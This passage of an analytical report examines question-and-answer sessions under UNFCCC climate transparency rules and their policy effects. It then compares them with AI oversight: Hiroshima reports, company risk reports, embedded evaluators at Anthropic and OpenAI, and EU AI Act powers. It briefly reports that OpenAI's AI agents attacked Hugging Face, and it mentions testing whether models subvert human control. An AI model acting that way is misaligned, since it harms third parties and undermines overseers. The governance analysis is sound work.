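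Guyana gave the most evasive answer of the 43. Its report described a plan to depend less on imported fossil fuels and also an increase in offshore gas exploration, and Canada asked how the two priorities would interact. Guyana described a pipeline and a 300-megawatt power station that would burn domestic gas instead of imported heavy fuel oil, and concluded that more exploration would "simultaneously reduce emissions". Replacing oil with gas in one power station may well cut emissions, but the gas for it comes from a field that Guyana has already found. Guyana didn't explain why it needs to explore for more.

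It is also hard to reconcile with another exchange in the same UNFCCC compilation. Japan pointed out that Guyana's own projections showed energy emissions rising, mainly because of oil and gas. Guyana did not dispute this and replied with details of its controls on gas flaring, including a charge of $50 per tonne of CO2 above the permitted amount.

Norway got no searching written questions. Only Australia and Canada submitted any, and according to the UNFCCC, the closest either came to asking about Norway's main export was Canada's question about how it measures emissions from the oil and gas sector. Norway explained that operators scan every offshore installation for leaks with infrared cameras at least once a year. Neither country asked in writing how much oil and gas Norway plans to keep producing. Norway might have called that question out of scope, since its NDC doesn't cover the fuel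 its customers burn, but other governments would have learned something even from that reply.

### The questions that ran out of time

Most spoken questions are recorded only on video. The exceptions are those a Party had no time to answer during the session, which appear in its written replies afterwards. China and Norway each had two of these in June 2026. None of the four was about data or methods, whereas 20 of the 27 written questions to the same two countries were.

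Canada's question to China about coal was one of the four, and none of the 19 written questions had mentioned coal. The Cook Islands asked how China's expansion of renewable energy could help small islands and the poorest countries. China gave totals for all developing countries, such as 56 cooperation agreements with 43 of them, but no figure for small islands. UNFCCC's *Written responses by Norway* (2026) includes a question from Czechia about an international pledge to cut methane and one from Malawi about climate finance.

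Four questions prove little, and these leftover questions may differ from the ones that countries answered on the spot. But the exchange between Malawi and Norway suggests what changes when poorer countries take part. Most of the written questions about money in the sample concerned how officials count it. The United Kingdom, for instance, asked China how it was overcoming its difficulties in reporting the finance it receives. Malawi asked whether the money would come, and how Norway would increase it and make it more predictable and easier to obtain. Norway answered that it would keep to its current target for 2026 and that a later one was "under consideration". The answer contains little detail, but it puts on record that Norway had not yet decided what to promise after 2026.

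Canada put questions to China in both forms, which gives a little evidence on whether the difference comes from the spoken form or only from the people who use it. It wrote six questions, five of them about data and methods, and then raised coal aloud. A ministry's inventory experts probably draft most of the written questions, while the delegate in the room is more likely to be a negotiator who has just heard the other country describe its successes.

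The bluntest question in the available records was also first asked in a meeting. At the older session for developed countries in June 2021, India asked Canada why its emissions had risen sharply between 1990 and 2018. Canada's reply, in UNFCCC's *Responses of Canada to raised questions during the SBI MA session* (2021), opens by comparing 2018 with 2005, which shows a fall of 0.1% rather than a rise. It then describes the growth since 1990 and names oil and gas extraction as a main cause of the increases since 2009. India has spoken at two FMCP sessions and has never sent a written question.

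### Does it help to have someone in the room?

Writing is better for a public record. According to the UNFCCC, Andorra answered one of South Korea's questions with a table of its refrigerant gases by chemical, data it had left out of its report. Panama listed more than a dozen assumptions behind its energy forecasts. No official could usefully read either answer out in three minutes. Some questions also suit writing better. In the UNFCCC's compilation, Japan asked Canada what one statistical method for handling uncertainty had added over another, a question few ministers could answer without help.

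Questions that a session has no time for are better recorded than those a country answers in the room, because the unanswered ones get a document. These documents are still rough. Malawi's published question to Norway refers to the "first grub stock take", which must mean the Global Stocktake.

The meeting puts a named person in front of the questioners. The UNFCCC lists the official who represented each Party, whereas written answers carry only the country's name. Other governments can't choose that official, however, and the one who attends need not know the details. Each Party could name up to five experts to answer by video, according to UNFCCC's *Information session on the Third Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026). A delegate who doesn't want to answer can also talk about something else until time runs out, and the reply then comes in an unsigned document. There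 is no evidence that anyone has done this on purpose.

The chance to ask follow-up questions should be the strongest reason to meet. The written round does not allow them, so Canada could not reply online to Guyana's answer about gas by comparing it with the projections Japan had cited. Canada could have done this in the meeting, where it was one of the 15 Parties that spoke. The official summary names the speakers but not their subjects, so only the recording would show whether anyone asked a follow-up question.

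The coal exchange shows that follow-up can work, at least by accident. South Korea asked China in writing about fossil fuels and got an answer about renewables. Canada then asked aloud about coal and got coal's share of the energy mix, though only after two weeks of negotiations and a written reply. Canada based its question on China's presentation and may not have had South Korea's in mind. Still, the two governments together got more information than either had alone. To follow up deliberately, delegates would only need to read the written answers before the meeting and pick out the weak ones.

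The format makes it harder than it should be to repeat a question to one country. The plan for June 2026 gave each set of four to six countries 30 minutes for statements and then one combined hour of questions, so a delegate who repeated a question to one country took time from all the others in the set.

Another reason to hold a meeting is that it can attract ministers and journalists. Ministers are unlikely to answer written questions online themselves, but Australia's climate minister attended in June 2026. In August 2025, C2ES was still recommending more outreach to the press and presentations that the public could follow, which suggests that coverage had been slight. Neither proposal depends much on spoken questions. A minister can attract attention with a five-minute statement and leave the answers to somebody else.

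### Learning between officials

The informal dialogues are the part of the FMCP best suited to learning, since officials can admit a problem there without an audience. At the first session the dialogues had a two-hour slot, as long as the formal meeting, according to UNFCCC's *First working group session of the Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress*. For June 2026 the secretariat gave each answering Party a table in a lounge, and other delegates moved between the tables with printed cards to start the conversation. A bell every five minutes signalled that delegates could move on, but those who had found a useful contact could stay.

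The officials at the tables had all just taken a report through expert review and a public session, so they had the freshest experience to share with one another. But the secretariat divided the 37 Parties between two lunchtimes, and each had to stay at its own table on its day. A country with only one expert present could visit the tables on the other day, but not those of the 17 or 18 countries that shared its own.

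C2ES attributes the first dialogue's good reception to the chance it gave technical negotiators to compare practice, and UN Climate Change told delegates that the dialogue had let them "dive deeper" into the three countries' experience. Both are judgements about the hour-long session itself. Nobody has published evidence that it led an official to do anything differently at home.

Officials learn from one another, but they may not need the FMCP to do so. Australia asked China in writing about exchanges with other countries that could improve China's reporting. China replied that its team had benefited from discussions with Australia, the EU and Germany while preparing its report, which it submitted six months before the first FMCP. A written question can also start such contact as well as a conversation over lunch can. For example, China told Canada that it had not used artificial intelligence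 in its inventory and offered to discuss Canada's experience.

### Too polite?

In May 2026, C2ES criticised governments for using the FMCP mostly for technical exchanges, although its designers had meant it for difficult conversations. It argued that governments can already raise technical points in the written round, so they should save the meeting for contentious ones. C2ES says some countries in Belém invited hard questions and felt they got none, but it doesn't name them, and they may not have expected any. Still, the UNFCCC's summary of that session supports the broader complaint, since it describes the written questions as largely technical.

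C2ES proposed that the governments presiding over recent and coming summits send ministers or other senior figures. It wanted Parties to ask political questions, such as who is responsible for climate finance, where policies fall short of targets, and what has happened to the parts of an NDC that a developing country will carry out only with foreign support. It also suggested that countries present the international initiatives they have joined, such as the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, and called on researchers, campaigners and companies to compare governments' commitments with those governments' domestic policies and point out the gaps.

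The proposal on political questions matters most, and it requires no extra resources. A few weeks later, Malawi and Canada did roughly what it recommends, though probably not because of it. The proposal on outside groups may be the most practical, because few people have time to read the reports. A research institute that found a discrepancy between two pages of a BTR could give a delegate from Belize or Samoa a question to ask about it. Presenting more initiatives would work against both proposals, because describing an alliance's achievements takes time away from questions.

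There is also a serious case for a gentle session. Governments face no penalty for staying away, so one that sees its neighbour questioned harshly may choose to submit its own report late. Simon Stiell, the head of the secretariat, called the first FMCP "a dialogue, not a review" in UNFCCC's *New Era of Climate Transparency Begins at June Climate Meetings*. C2ES (2025) made the same distinction: experts assess a report, and governments then hold an open discussion of successes and challenges. Even in its May 2026 criticism, C2ES valued the FMCP as a safe space.

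Gentle questions can also produce candid answers. When New Zealand asked China for an update on its emissions projections, China admitted that it would not have any ready for its second report either. In answer to Canada, Norway said it had no full system for making sure its inventory reflects the effect of its climate measures. The United Kingdom asked Panama about successes and challenges with its planned carbon market. Panama said it had no successes to report yet and that it was still unclear who legally owned the carbon in forests on Indigenous land.

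But admissions like these are fairly easy to make. China followed its own by saying it was looking for financial and technical support, and a developing country that wants help with its reporting has good reason to describe its difficulties. A government has much less reason to admit that a target is out of reach or that coal use will grow, and friendly questions about data don't show whether it would.

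Gentle questioning has not guaranteed participation, either. *Performing accountability* found that the earlier session for developing countries was full of compliments, and dozens of countries still avoided it by sending no report. Countries can also raise hard subjects politely. Canada acknowledged China's successes before asking about coal, and China answered at length. Nobody yet knows whether tougher questions would drive countries away, because so few governments have asked any. The first evidence should come in 2027 and 2028, when the countries that were asked tougher questions are due to submit their second reports.

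## Have the sessions changed national policy?

There appears to be no documented case of a government changing a climate policy because another government questioned it at one of these sessions. There is better evidence for smaller effects. Many countries' reports have improved, and some governments have made more permanent arrangements for collecting climate data. But most research covers reports, expert reviews and questions together, so it is hard to tell how much the questions contributed.

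The most detailed evidence comes from interviews that researchers conducted between 2016 and 2020 with seven officials from Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Mexico. The researchers also spoke to UNFCCC staff and to experts who analyse countries' reports, watched the five countries take questions at the FSV, and compared each country's first report with its later ones. The officials worked on climate reporting, so they had some reason to speak well of it, although several complained about it.

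### Better reports

Officials from all five countries said the expert analysis had improved their technical skills. Brazil, China and Indonesia, for example, mentioned using country-specific emission factors, which convert an activity, such as burning a tonne of coal, into an amount of greenhouse gas. The officials valued the FSV for the chance to hear how other countries organised the work. India wanted to know how other large developing countries collected their data, and China wanted to know how others had set up lasting inventory systems. The FSV probably helped a little, but the officials gave more specific examples of what they had learned from the experts.

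Brazil's reports offer a rough test of whether feedback matters. Brazil prepared its second report too early to use the experts' comments, and the experts found that it lacked updated emissions data, which the third report included. This fits the idea that feedback helps, but it is only one country, and by the third report Brazil had received both comments from experts and questions from governments, so their effects can't be separated.

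Across all countries, however, compliance with the UNFCCC's reporting requirements has varied widely, with no clear general improvement since 2014. *Transparency in multilateral climate governance*, published by the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, reports this finding using scores taken from the UNFCCC's own reviews. It updates *Transparency Adherence Indices* (2021), a paper in *Climate Policy* in which Romain Weikmans of the Free University of Brussels and Aarti Gupta of Wageningen University in the Netherlands presented a way to score countries' compliance.

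This does not contradict the progress of countries such as Namibia. The index counts only mandatory requirements, so a developing country that voluntarily switched to the 2006 inventory guidelines could improve its inventory without raising its score. But years of reviews and questions did not improve every report. Indonesia adopted the 2006 guidelines in full, yet the experts rated its second inventory below its first, partly because the second left out emissions from shipping and aviation.

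### Offices and data

A government can't easily produce a report every two years without people whose job it is. All five countries in the interviews changed how they organised the work, although their officials still described serious problems.

| Country | Change | Problem that officials described |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Permanent arrangements instead of ad hoc ones, with many more public and private bodies involved | Agencies did not share an understanding of why transparency mattered |
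| China | Moved its climate focal point from the national development agency to the environment ministry | Outside consultants collected data project by project |
| India | Three more institutions working on the inventory, climate actions and reporting | Money for preparing reports arrived late |
| Indonesia | Inventory systems in the provinces as well as nationally | Trained staff rotated to other posts |
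| Mexico | Permanent arrangements instead of ad hoc ones | Too few dedicated and knowledgeable staff |

If the UNFCCC contributed to these changes, it was more likely through the duty to report every two years than through the questions. Kamil, Bush and Gupta (2021), in *Does climate transparency enhance the reflexive capacity of state actors*, found that in Indonesia's energy sector, the country's own system for measuring and reporting emissions had helped officials reorganise institutions and sort out competing rules. Officials work with that system all year, whereas a country's turn at the FSV lasted about half an hour.

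The institution most likely to owe something to the sessions is a group that Brazil set up with other Portuguese-speaking countries. Experts from these countries share experience and help one another prepare for the expert analysis and the FSV. One of the group's aims was to overcome the language barrier.

Better data can also change what a government claims. Brazil listed the same number of climate actions in all three of its reports, but the other four countries listed fewer in their second report than in their first, mostly because they had reclassified actions. Indonesia may also have dropped some that nobody could verify, which would make its report more honest but would not by itself cut emissions.

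### From a question to a policy

Weikmans, van Asselt and Roberts (2019), in *Transparency requirements under the Paris Agreement and their (un)likely impact*, describe six ways in which reporting and review might lead governments to adopt stronger targets. Officials may notice a gap while compiling the data. Campaigners abroad may compare countries, and opposition politicians or courts at home may use the figures. Evidence that rich countries are paying what they promised may persuade poorer ones to do more, and the Global Stocktake may show that the world is off course. Finally, a government that has to explain itself to other governments may do more to protect its reputation, which is the effect the sessions are designed to produce. Weikmans and colleagues call the relationship between transparency and ambition "largely untested".

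A question can change policy by this sixth route only if it exposes a gap, officials report the gap back home, ministers or the public care about it, and the government acts.

Questions expose gaps, but few are searching, and those that are mostly publicise what the government already knows. The EU, for example, based its question about New Zealand's 2030 target on New Zealand's own projections. Such questions may still make a government's failings harder to ignore.

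There is some evidence that officials consider the questions after the sessions end. An official from China's national centre for climate strategy told interviewers that the government took questions and feedback from the FSV "very seriously" and would consider them when updating its NDC. This is the clearest statement available that connects a session to a country's targets, but it only expresses an intention, and the official would probably have said it out of politeness anyway. An Indian official said that India had submitted its NDC well before its first two update reports, so it had no opportunity to use what it learned, and that it had not decided to revise the NDC.

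Even a willing official has to reach the right colleagues. Two of the experts noticed that countries' negotiators tended to prefer looser rules, while the technical officials who track policies at home mostly thought clear rules would help them. So the negotiator who hears a question may be the person least inclined to pass it on. Written questions may reach the right people before anyone travels to Bonn, because an environment ministry that has to answer one about coal or cattle will probably need to consult the ministry responsible. Nobody seems to have studied whether this happens.

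There is much less evidence that the sessions have influenced ministers or the public, since few ministers attend and press coverage seems to have been slight. Independent groups working outside the sessions, where they were free to call a pledge inadequate, have attracted more attention. Before the Paris conference, Climate Action Tracker and others published their own assessments of countries' pledges. According to Weikmans and colleagues, the media discussed these assessments, negotiators debated them in the corridors, and they strengthened the argument that governments needed to do more.

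The 2014 Lima session provides a check on the last step. Governments there challenged the 2020 targets of the EU, New Zealand and the United States, and all three later reported their results against the same targets. However, governments were about to negotiate the Paris Agreement and may have saved any extra effort for later targets, such as the 2025 target the United States had already announced.

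New Zealand abandoned its plan to price farm emissions sixteen months after other governments asked about it in Bonn, and by 2026 it expected to drop its rule on industrial coal as well. There is no sign that the prospect of awkward questions restrained it, though it might have weakened its climate policies further without them.

Indonesia has come closest of any government to crediting a session with a change. When discussing the FSV, one of its officials recalled that Indonesia had learned from India and China about preparing a renewable energy industry. The remark is about policy, not just reporting, and it suggests that Indonesia benefited from hearing what other developing countries had done rather than from pressure. But nobody has linked the lesson to a particular Indonesian policy, so the remark is at most evidence of learning.

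No formal procedure follows up a poor answer. Weikmans and colleagues describe a committee under the Paris Agreement that takes up a case when a country fails to submit a required report or to take part in the FMCP. The committee can also consider significant and persistent inconsistencies between a report and the rules, if the country consents. Neither provision covers a government that reports on time and then avoids a question about coal.

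The reporting rules could even weaken policy. Developing countries that need flexibility may report on three greenhouse gases instead of seven, but they must add any other gas their NDC covers. A government that wants a simpler report therefore has a reason to leave those gases out of its NDC. It isn't clear that any government has done this. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Pakistan covered only carbon dioxide in their first NDCs, but wrote them before the rules existed.

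### What governments and their partners report

Governments have said little in public about what the sessions did for them. The secretariat's survey after the first FMCP showed that delegates liked the format, but it did not show what anyone did afterwards. There seems to be no survey of whether the sessions led governments to change a policy.

Organisations that help countries with their reports make larger claims, mostly about the reporting system as a whole. *Benefits of climate transparency*, by the Partnership on Transparency in the Paris Agreement (PATPA) and the UNFCCC secretariat, uses examples from developed and developing countries to show how transparency can support a move towards net zero emissions. *Strengthening Trust and Impact*, an account by the Initiative for Climate Action Transparency (ICAT) of a June 2025 workshop in Bonn, calls transparency "a foundation for effective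 climate action".

*Climate transparency is key to unlocking finance and development*, from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), gives a more concrete example. Costa Rica uses the data in its first BTR to help design government bonds and investment funds for climate and nature projects. If investors buy those bonds, the report will have had a practical effect. But the benefit comes from having the data, whether or not another government asks about them. UNDP also credits protected areas and payments for ecosystem services with helping forests grow back to cover 60% of the country. The report describes those policies, but the example does not show that reporting produced them.

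These organisations exist partly to promote reporting, so they look for success stories. The examples may well be accurate, but a collection of successes cannot show how often a report made no difference.

### The critics

Researchers centred on Wageningen University have argued for several years that the benefits of transparency are mostly assumed. *Transparency in multilateral climate politics* (Gupta and van Asselt, 2017) argued that the link between transparency and accountability was less straightforward than people thought. *Climate transparency's unmet promises* (Gupta, van Asselt and colleagues, 2025) went further, concluding that three promised benefits could not be said to have materialised. The 2025 paper is an opinion article in *PLOS Climate* that tests each claim against one or two examples and does not measure effects systematically.

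On accountability, their main example is climate finance. Developed countries have reported on it in growing detail, but governments have never agreed on what counts as climate finance, so people still doubt the figures. They add that expert reviewers are not allowed to judge whether a country's efforts are fair or ambitious. On access to money, they point out that Kenya and the Philippines are among the largest recipients of climate finance despite having submitted very few reports, while the least developed countries have reported many needs and still receive too little. These examples show that reporting is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting money. It could still help, and it plainly attracts money for reporting itself. China, for instance, applied to an international fund for help improving its emissions inventory.

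Gupta and colleagues argue that if reporting led to stronger policy, the countries that report most extensively should be the most ambitious, but "no such pattern is discernible". They cite the adherence indices, which measure only reporting. Any comparison also needs a measure of ambition, and governments have never agreed on one. In the record of their dataset, Weikmans and Gupta wrote more cautiously that the assumed link between transparency and climate action "needs further analysis". Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because rich countries find it easier to report and also differ from poor ones in many other ways. Gupta and colleagues accept that many factors drive ambition and that nobody can assume a direct causal link.

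They also quote India, which made a similar argument in its third biennial update report in 2021. India wrote that if measuring, reporting and verification were supposed to increase ambition, decades of advocacy by developed countries had "produced scant results by their own standards". India had long resisted heavier reporting duties, so it was defending its own position. But it was fair to make this argument to governments that had told developing countries that more transparency would produce more action.

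The figures give India some support. Developed countries reported that their combined emissions fell by 17.3% between 1990 and 2021, not counting land use and forests. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had earlier indicated that these emissions needed to fall by 25–40% by 2020. However, they might have fallen even less without the reporting.

Those emissions figures come from *Making transparent the accountability deficit in the global climate regime* (Gupta and van Deursen, 2025), the closest study of what happens after a report reveals something embarrassing. It follows the secretariat's 2023 synthesis of developed countries' reports through three conferences, each attended by at least one of the two researchers. The synthesis showed that no developed country was on course for its 2030 target under the policies then in place. It also put developed countries' climate finance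 at an average of $51.6 billion a year in 2019 and 2020. Their goal was to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, although that goal also included private money.

In Dubai in 2023, developing countries proposed that the conclusions state how far developed countries had fallen short, but developed countries opposed this. In Bonn in June 2024, Brazil, speaking also for South Africa, India and China, asked what more developed countries would do. Developed countries replied that the synthesis was out of date and left out their latest policies. Developing countries then proposed a follow-up process in which developed countries would explain their additional measures, but governments could not agree on one. In Baku that November, developed countries objected to "noting" any particular figure because that could be cherry-picking, and governments postponed the matter again.

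Gupta and van Deursen conclude that the attempt to hold developed countries to account failed in this instance. They are right about the negotiation, but the case may be weaker evidence about question sessions. The negotiators were trying to agree on a text, and any country could block a sentence it disliked. In a question session, a government can ask any question without other countries' agreement. Developing countries had that chance in the MA at the same Bonn conference, though they asked only spoken questions there.

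In *Is Enhanced Transparency the “Backbone” of the Paris Agreement?*, van Deursen and Gupta (2024), also from Wageningen, used the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reports on 25 negotiating sessions from 2009 to 2015 to trace what each side wanted. They found that the new transparency framework is stricter almost exclusively for developing countries, and in some respects looser for developed ones. They also thought detailed reporting might in practice limit countries' freedom to choose their own targets, which would be an effect on policy, but they gave no example of it.

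A companion article, *Transparency is what states make of it* (van Deursen and Gupta, 2024), looks at subjects other than cutting emissions. It draws on 72 government submissions and 12 interviews, among other sources, and finds that the framework gives little space to what developing countries need in order to adapt to climate change. Poor countries with very low emissions may therefore spend scarce staff time on data of little use to them. This is a good reason to doubt that reporting will improve every country's policies. However, nine of the 12 interviewees were from developed countries, so the interviews are weaker evidence of how ministries in poorer countries use the information.

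Max van Deursen's doctoral research partly fills that gap with case studies in India and South Africa (Earth System Governance, *Max van Deursen*). Van Deursen, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used interviews, a focus group and documents for the Indian study. They found that India embraced reporting, used it strategically for domestic priorities, and sometimes dismissed the need for ever more detail. Such a government will probably use a question from abroad when it suits existing plans and ignore it otherwise. Van Deursen defended his thesis in May 2026, and its summary, *Multilateralism for Whom?* (Wageningen University & Research, 2026), reports "limited evidence" that transparency holds less ambitious countries to account or leads to more climate action.

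All this criticism comes from a small group of researchers. Gupta co-wrote most of these works as well as *Performing accountability*, and several of them cite one another, so they are better read as one research programme with a consistent view than as many independent findings. The critics still have a stronger case than the promoters because they describe their methods and look for failures as well as successes.

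### How much does the criticism prove?

Defenders of the sessions can reply that governments never set them up to raise ambition. This is a reasonable answer to India's complaint, but a weaker one on accountability, which is part of the FMCP's official aim. Gupta and van Deursen quote the European Commission welcoming the first BTRs as the start of "a new era of accountability". And since the FMCP is about carrying out NDCs, it is fair to ask whether it helps countries do so.

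Defenders can also argue that nobody has looked hard enough, and the critics largely agree. Gupta and colleagues complain that there is little empirical research. Harrould-Kolieb, Van Asselt and colleagues (2023), who reviewed theories of why states comply with agreements, write that little is known about how reporting and review produce their expected effects. But the sessions have been public since 2014, and organisers have invited countries to share success stories. If questions had often led to new policies, a few examples would probably have surfaced by now. Still, some examples may exist that nobody has announced, because few ministers would tell voters that a policy was another country's idea.

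According to Gupta and colleagues, transparency took the largest share of the UNFCCC secretariat's core budget in 2024. Weikmans and colleagues cite an estimate that one expert review takes 153 working days if the experts visit the country and 83 if they work remotely. Most of the money and time therefore goes into the reports and reviews. A country's turn in the FMCP takes less than 20 minutes of meeting time, plus the work of answering questions. Even a small benefit could justify that, provided governments were going to write and review the reports anyway.

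The FMCP is also less than two years old, and most climate policies take longer than that to design and adopt. Its wider scope may eventually make a difference. Gupta and van Deursen predicted in 2025 that developed countries might use the common system to press large developing ones. The June 2026 session partly fits this prediction, since wealthy Parties sent China many written questions but few probing ones.

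The second BTRs will allow a better test, because only some Parties will have answered questions on their first report before the second is due. Researchers could check whether those Parties fixed more of the problems that experts had found, and whether policies that drew questions changed more often than other policies. Any difference between the Parties might have other causes, because those that answered early may also have been the most motivated or the best staffed.

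## What do governments and AI companies report now, and who questions them?

As of December 2026, governments have no forum where they publicly answer one another's questions about reports on AI. Companies write most of the reports. Their questioners are mainly evaluators they invite and European Commission officials, who do not have to publish the replies.

Governments publish a lot about AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists several documents, including an American framework for managing AI risks, two model frameworks from Singapore and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan. These documents give guidance or announce intentions. A BTR is more useful to a questioner because it describes what a government has done.

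The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024, may eventually produce something similar. Article 24 requires each Party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty. The reports go to a conference of the Parties, which decides their format. No reports seem to be due yet.

### The Hiroshima reports

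The closest thing to a common report on AI comes from the G7, a group of seven large democracies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organisations that chose to follow the code were applying it.

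The result was a questionnaire, launched in February 2025. It follows the code's 11 actions and covers subjects such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Answering is voluntary. The OECD publishes the answers in full on its website and invites organisations to update them every year.

The OECD lists 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from October and November 2026. At least 15 organisations reported in both years, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list also includes a preparatory school in South Korea and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. No government has filed a report on itself. No Chinese organisation appears in either year, so other governments cannot use the list to learn how Chinese developers manage risk.

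Encouragement from a host government may lead more organisations to report. No French organisation filed in 2025, but ten did in 2026, after the OECD launched a simpler version of the questionnaire in Paris under France's G7 presidency. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026). By 19 November, about 20 of them had reports on the list. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI had pledged but had no 2026 report there yet.

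Nobody checks whether the answers are true, and the OECD warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication. It analysed the first round of reports as a group and planned to include reports submitted by 1 September 2026 in its next review. These group analyses may show which practices are common, but they don't replace an expert going through one company's report and asking about the gaps. The framework also has no stage at which governments or anyone else can question the organisations.

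### What companies publish themselves

Large AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which explain how they plan to handle dangerous capabilities, and system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all report testing for some dangerous capabilities. Developers generally publish system cards with new models, so the timing depends on product launches.

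Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also published risk reports in February and August 2026. These come closer to a BTR because outside experts have reviewed parts of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the February report, and Anthropic answered them. The reviewers also read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR saw a private version of the August report too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR was free to disagree publicly with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold.

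METR has also examined several companies at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one that included confidential information only where the companies had agreed to release it. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not the companies are launching anything.

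The published exchange most like a UNFCCC compilation is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), which prints the campaign group's questions to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the company's answers. The group asked, among other things, whether OpenAI had commissioned outside tests of a model before releasing it. OpenAI named the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, METR and two other organisations, and said outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model. Any government can read the answer, but the group could not compel OpenAI to give one.

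### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, had also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

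Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. The six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank examiner works for the government and the bank cannot refuse one. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

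OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each has its own subject and terms. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's and Transluce's at OpenAI. The OpenAI terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

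| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to subvert human control | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
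| Other limits on publishing | The company has no veto | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What evaluators may say about the limits | Whether they think a redaction was justified | How redactions and refusals to confirm affected their conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

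OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to staff OpenAI approved in advance, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, is probably right to welcome the programme and to conclude that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

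The rule on employees' statements is useful whether or not OpenAI confirms what they say. If an employee tells Apollo something important and OpenAI formally confirms it, it becomes the company's official answer. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would at least know that the company had declined to confirm something, even if they didn't know what it was. At a climate session, by contrast, a government can avoid answering a question about coal, and the official summary won't show it.

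Redactions can still remove most of what an outsider would want to check. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than its October announcement had described. Anthropic explained that the removed material could have helped other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that another government would have to take much of the assessment on trust.

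The companies also decide which outsiders may review them. OpenAI approves each of Transluce's staff and may screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. At the UNFCCC, governments nominate the experts. However, METR can say that a danger is greater than the company believes, whereas the UNFCCC's experts may not judge an NDC.

It is too early to know how regularly these evaluators will publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce's first assessment is a single six-week pilot, with a broader one intended for early 2027. The pilot's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and no government is listed as a recipient.

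### Questions from the European Commission

The European Commission can ask questions that companies are legally required to answer. The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". According to Scholefield and colleagues, the Act sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 computing operations in training.

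All providers must publish a summary of the content they used to train a model. Most must also keep technical documentation ready for the Commission's AI Office. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The Commission's voluntary 2025 code of practice comes closer to regular reporting. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each systemic-risk model, and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to deal with the risks.

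Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand this documentation and any other information it needs to check whether a provider is complying. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incomplete or misleading information.

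These powers are much stronger than those in the climate sessions, where New Zealand could have ignored a late question without penalty. But the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the public may never see a question or its answer. Governments outside the EU have no right to ask for either. The Commission acts as a regulator, and other governments may learn what it finds only if it takes formal action against a company.

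### The first UN Global Dialogue

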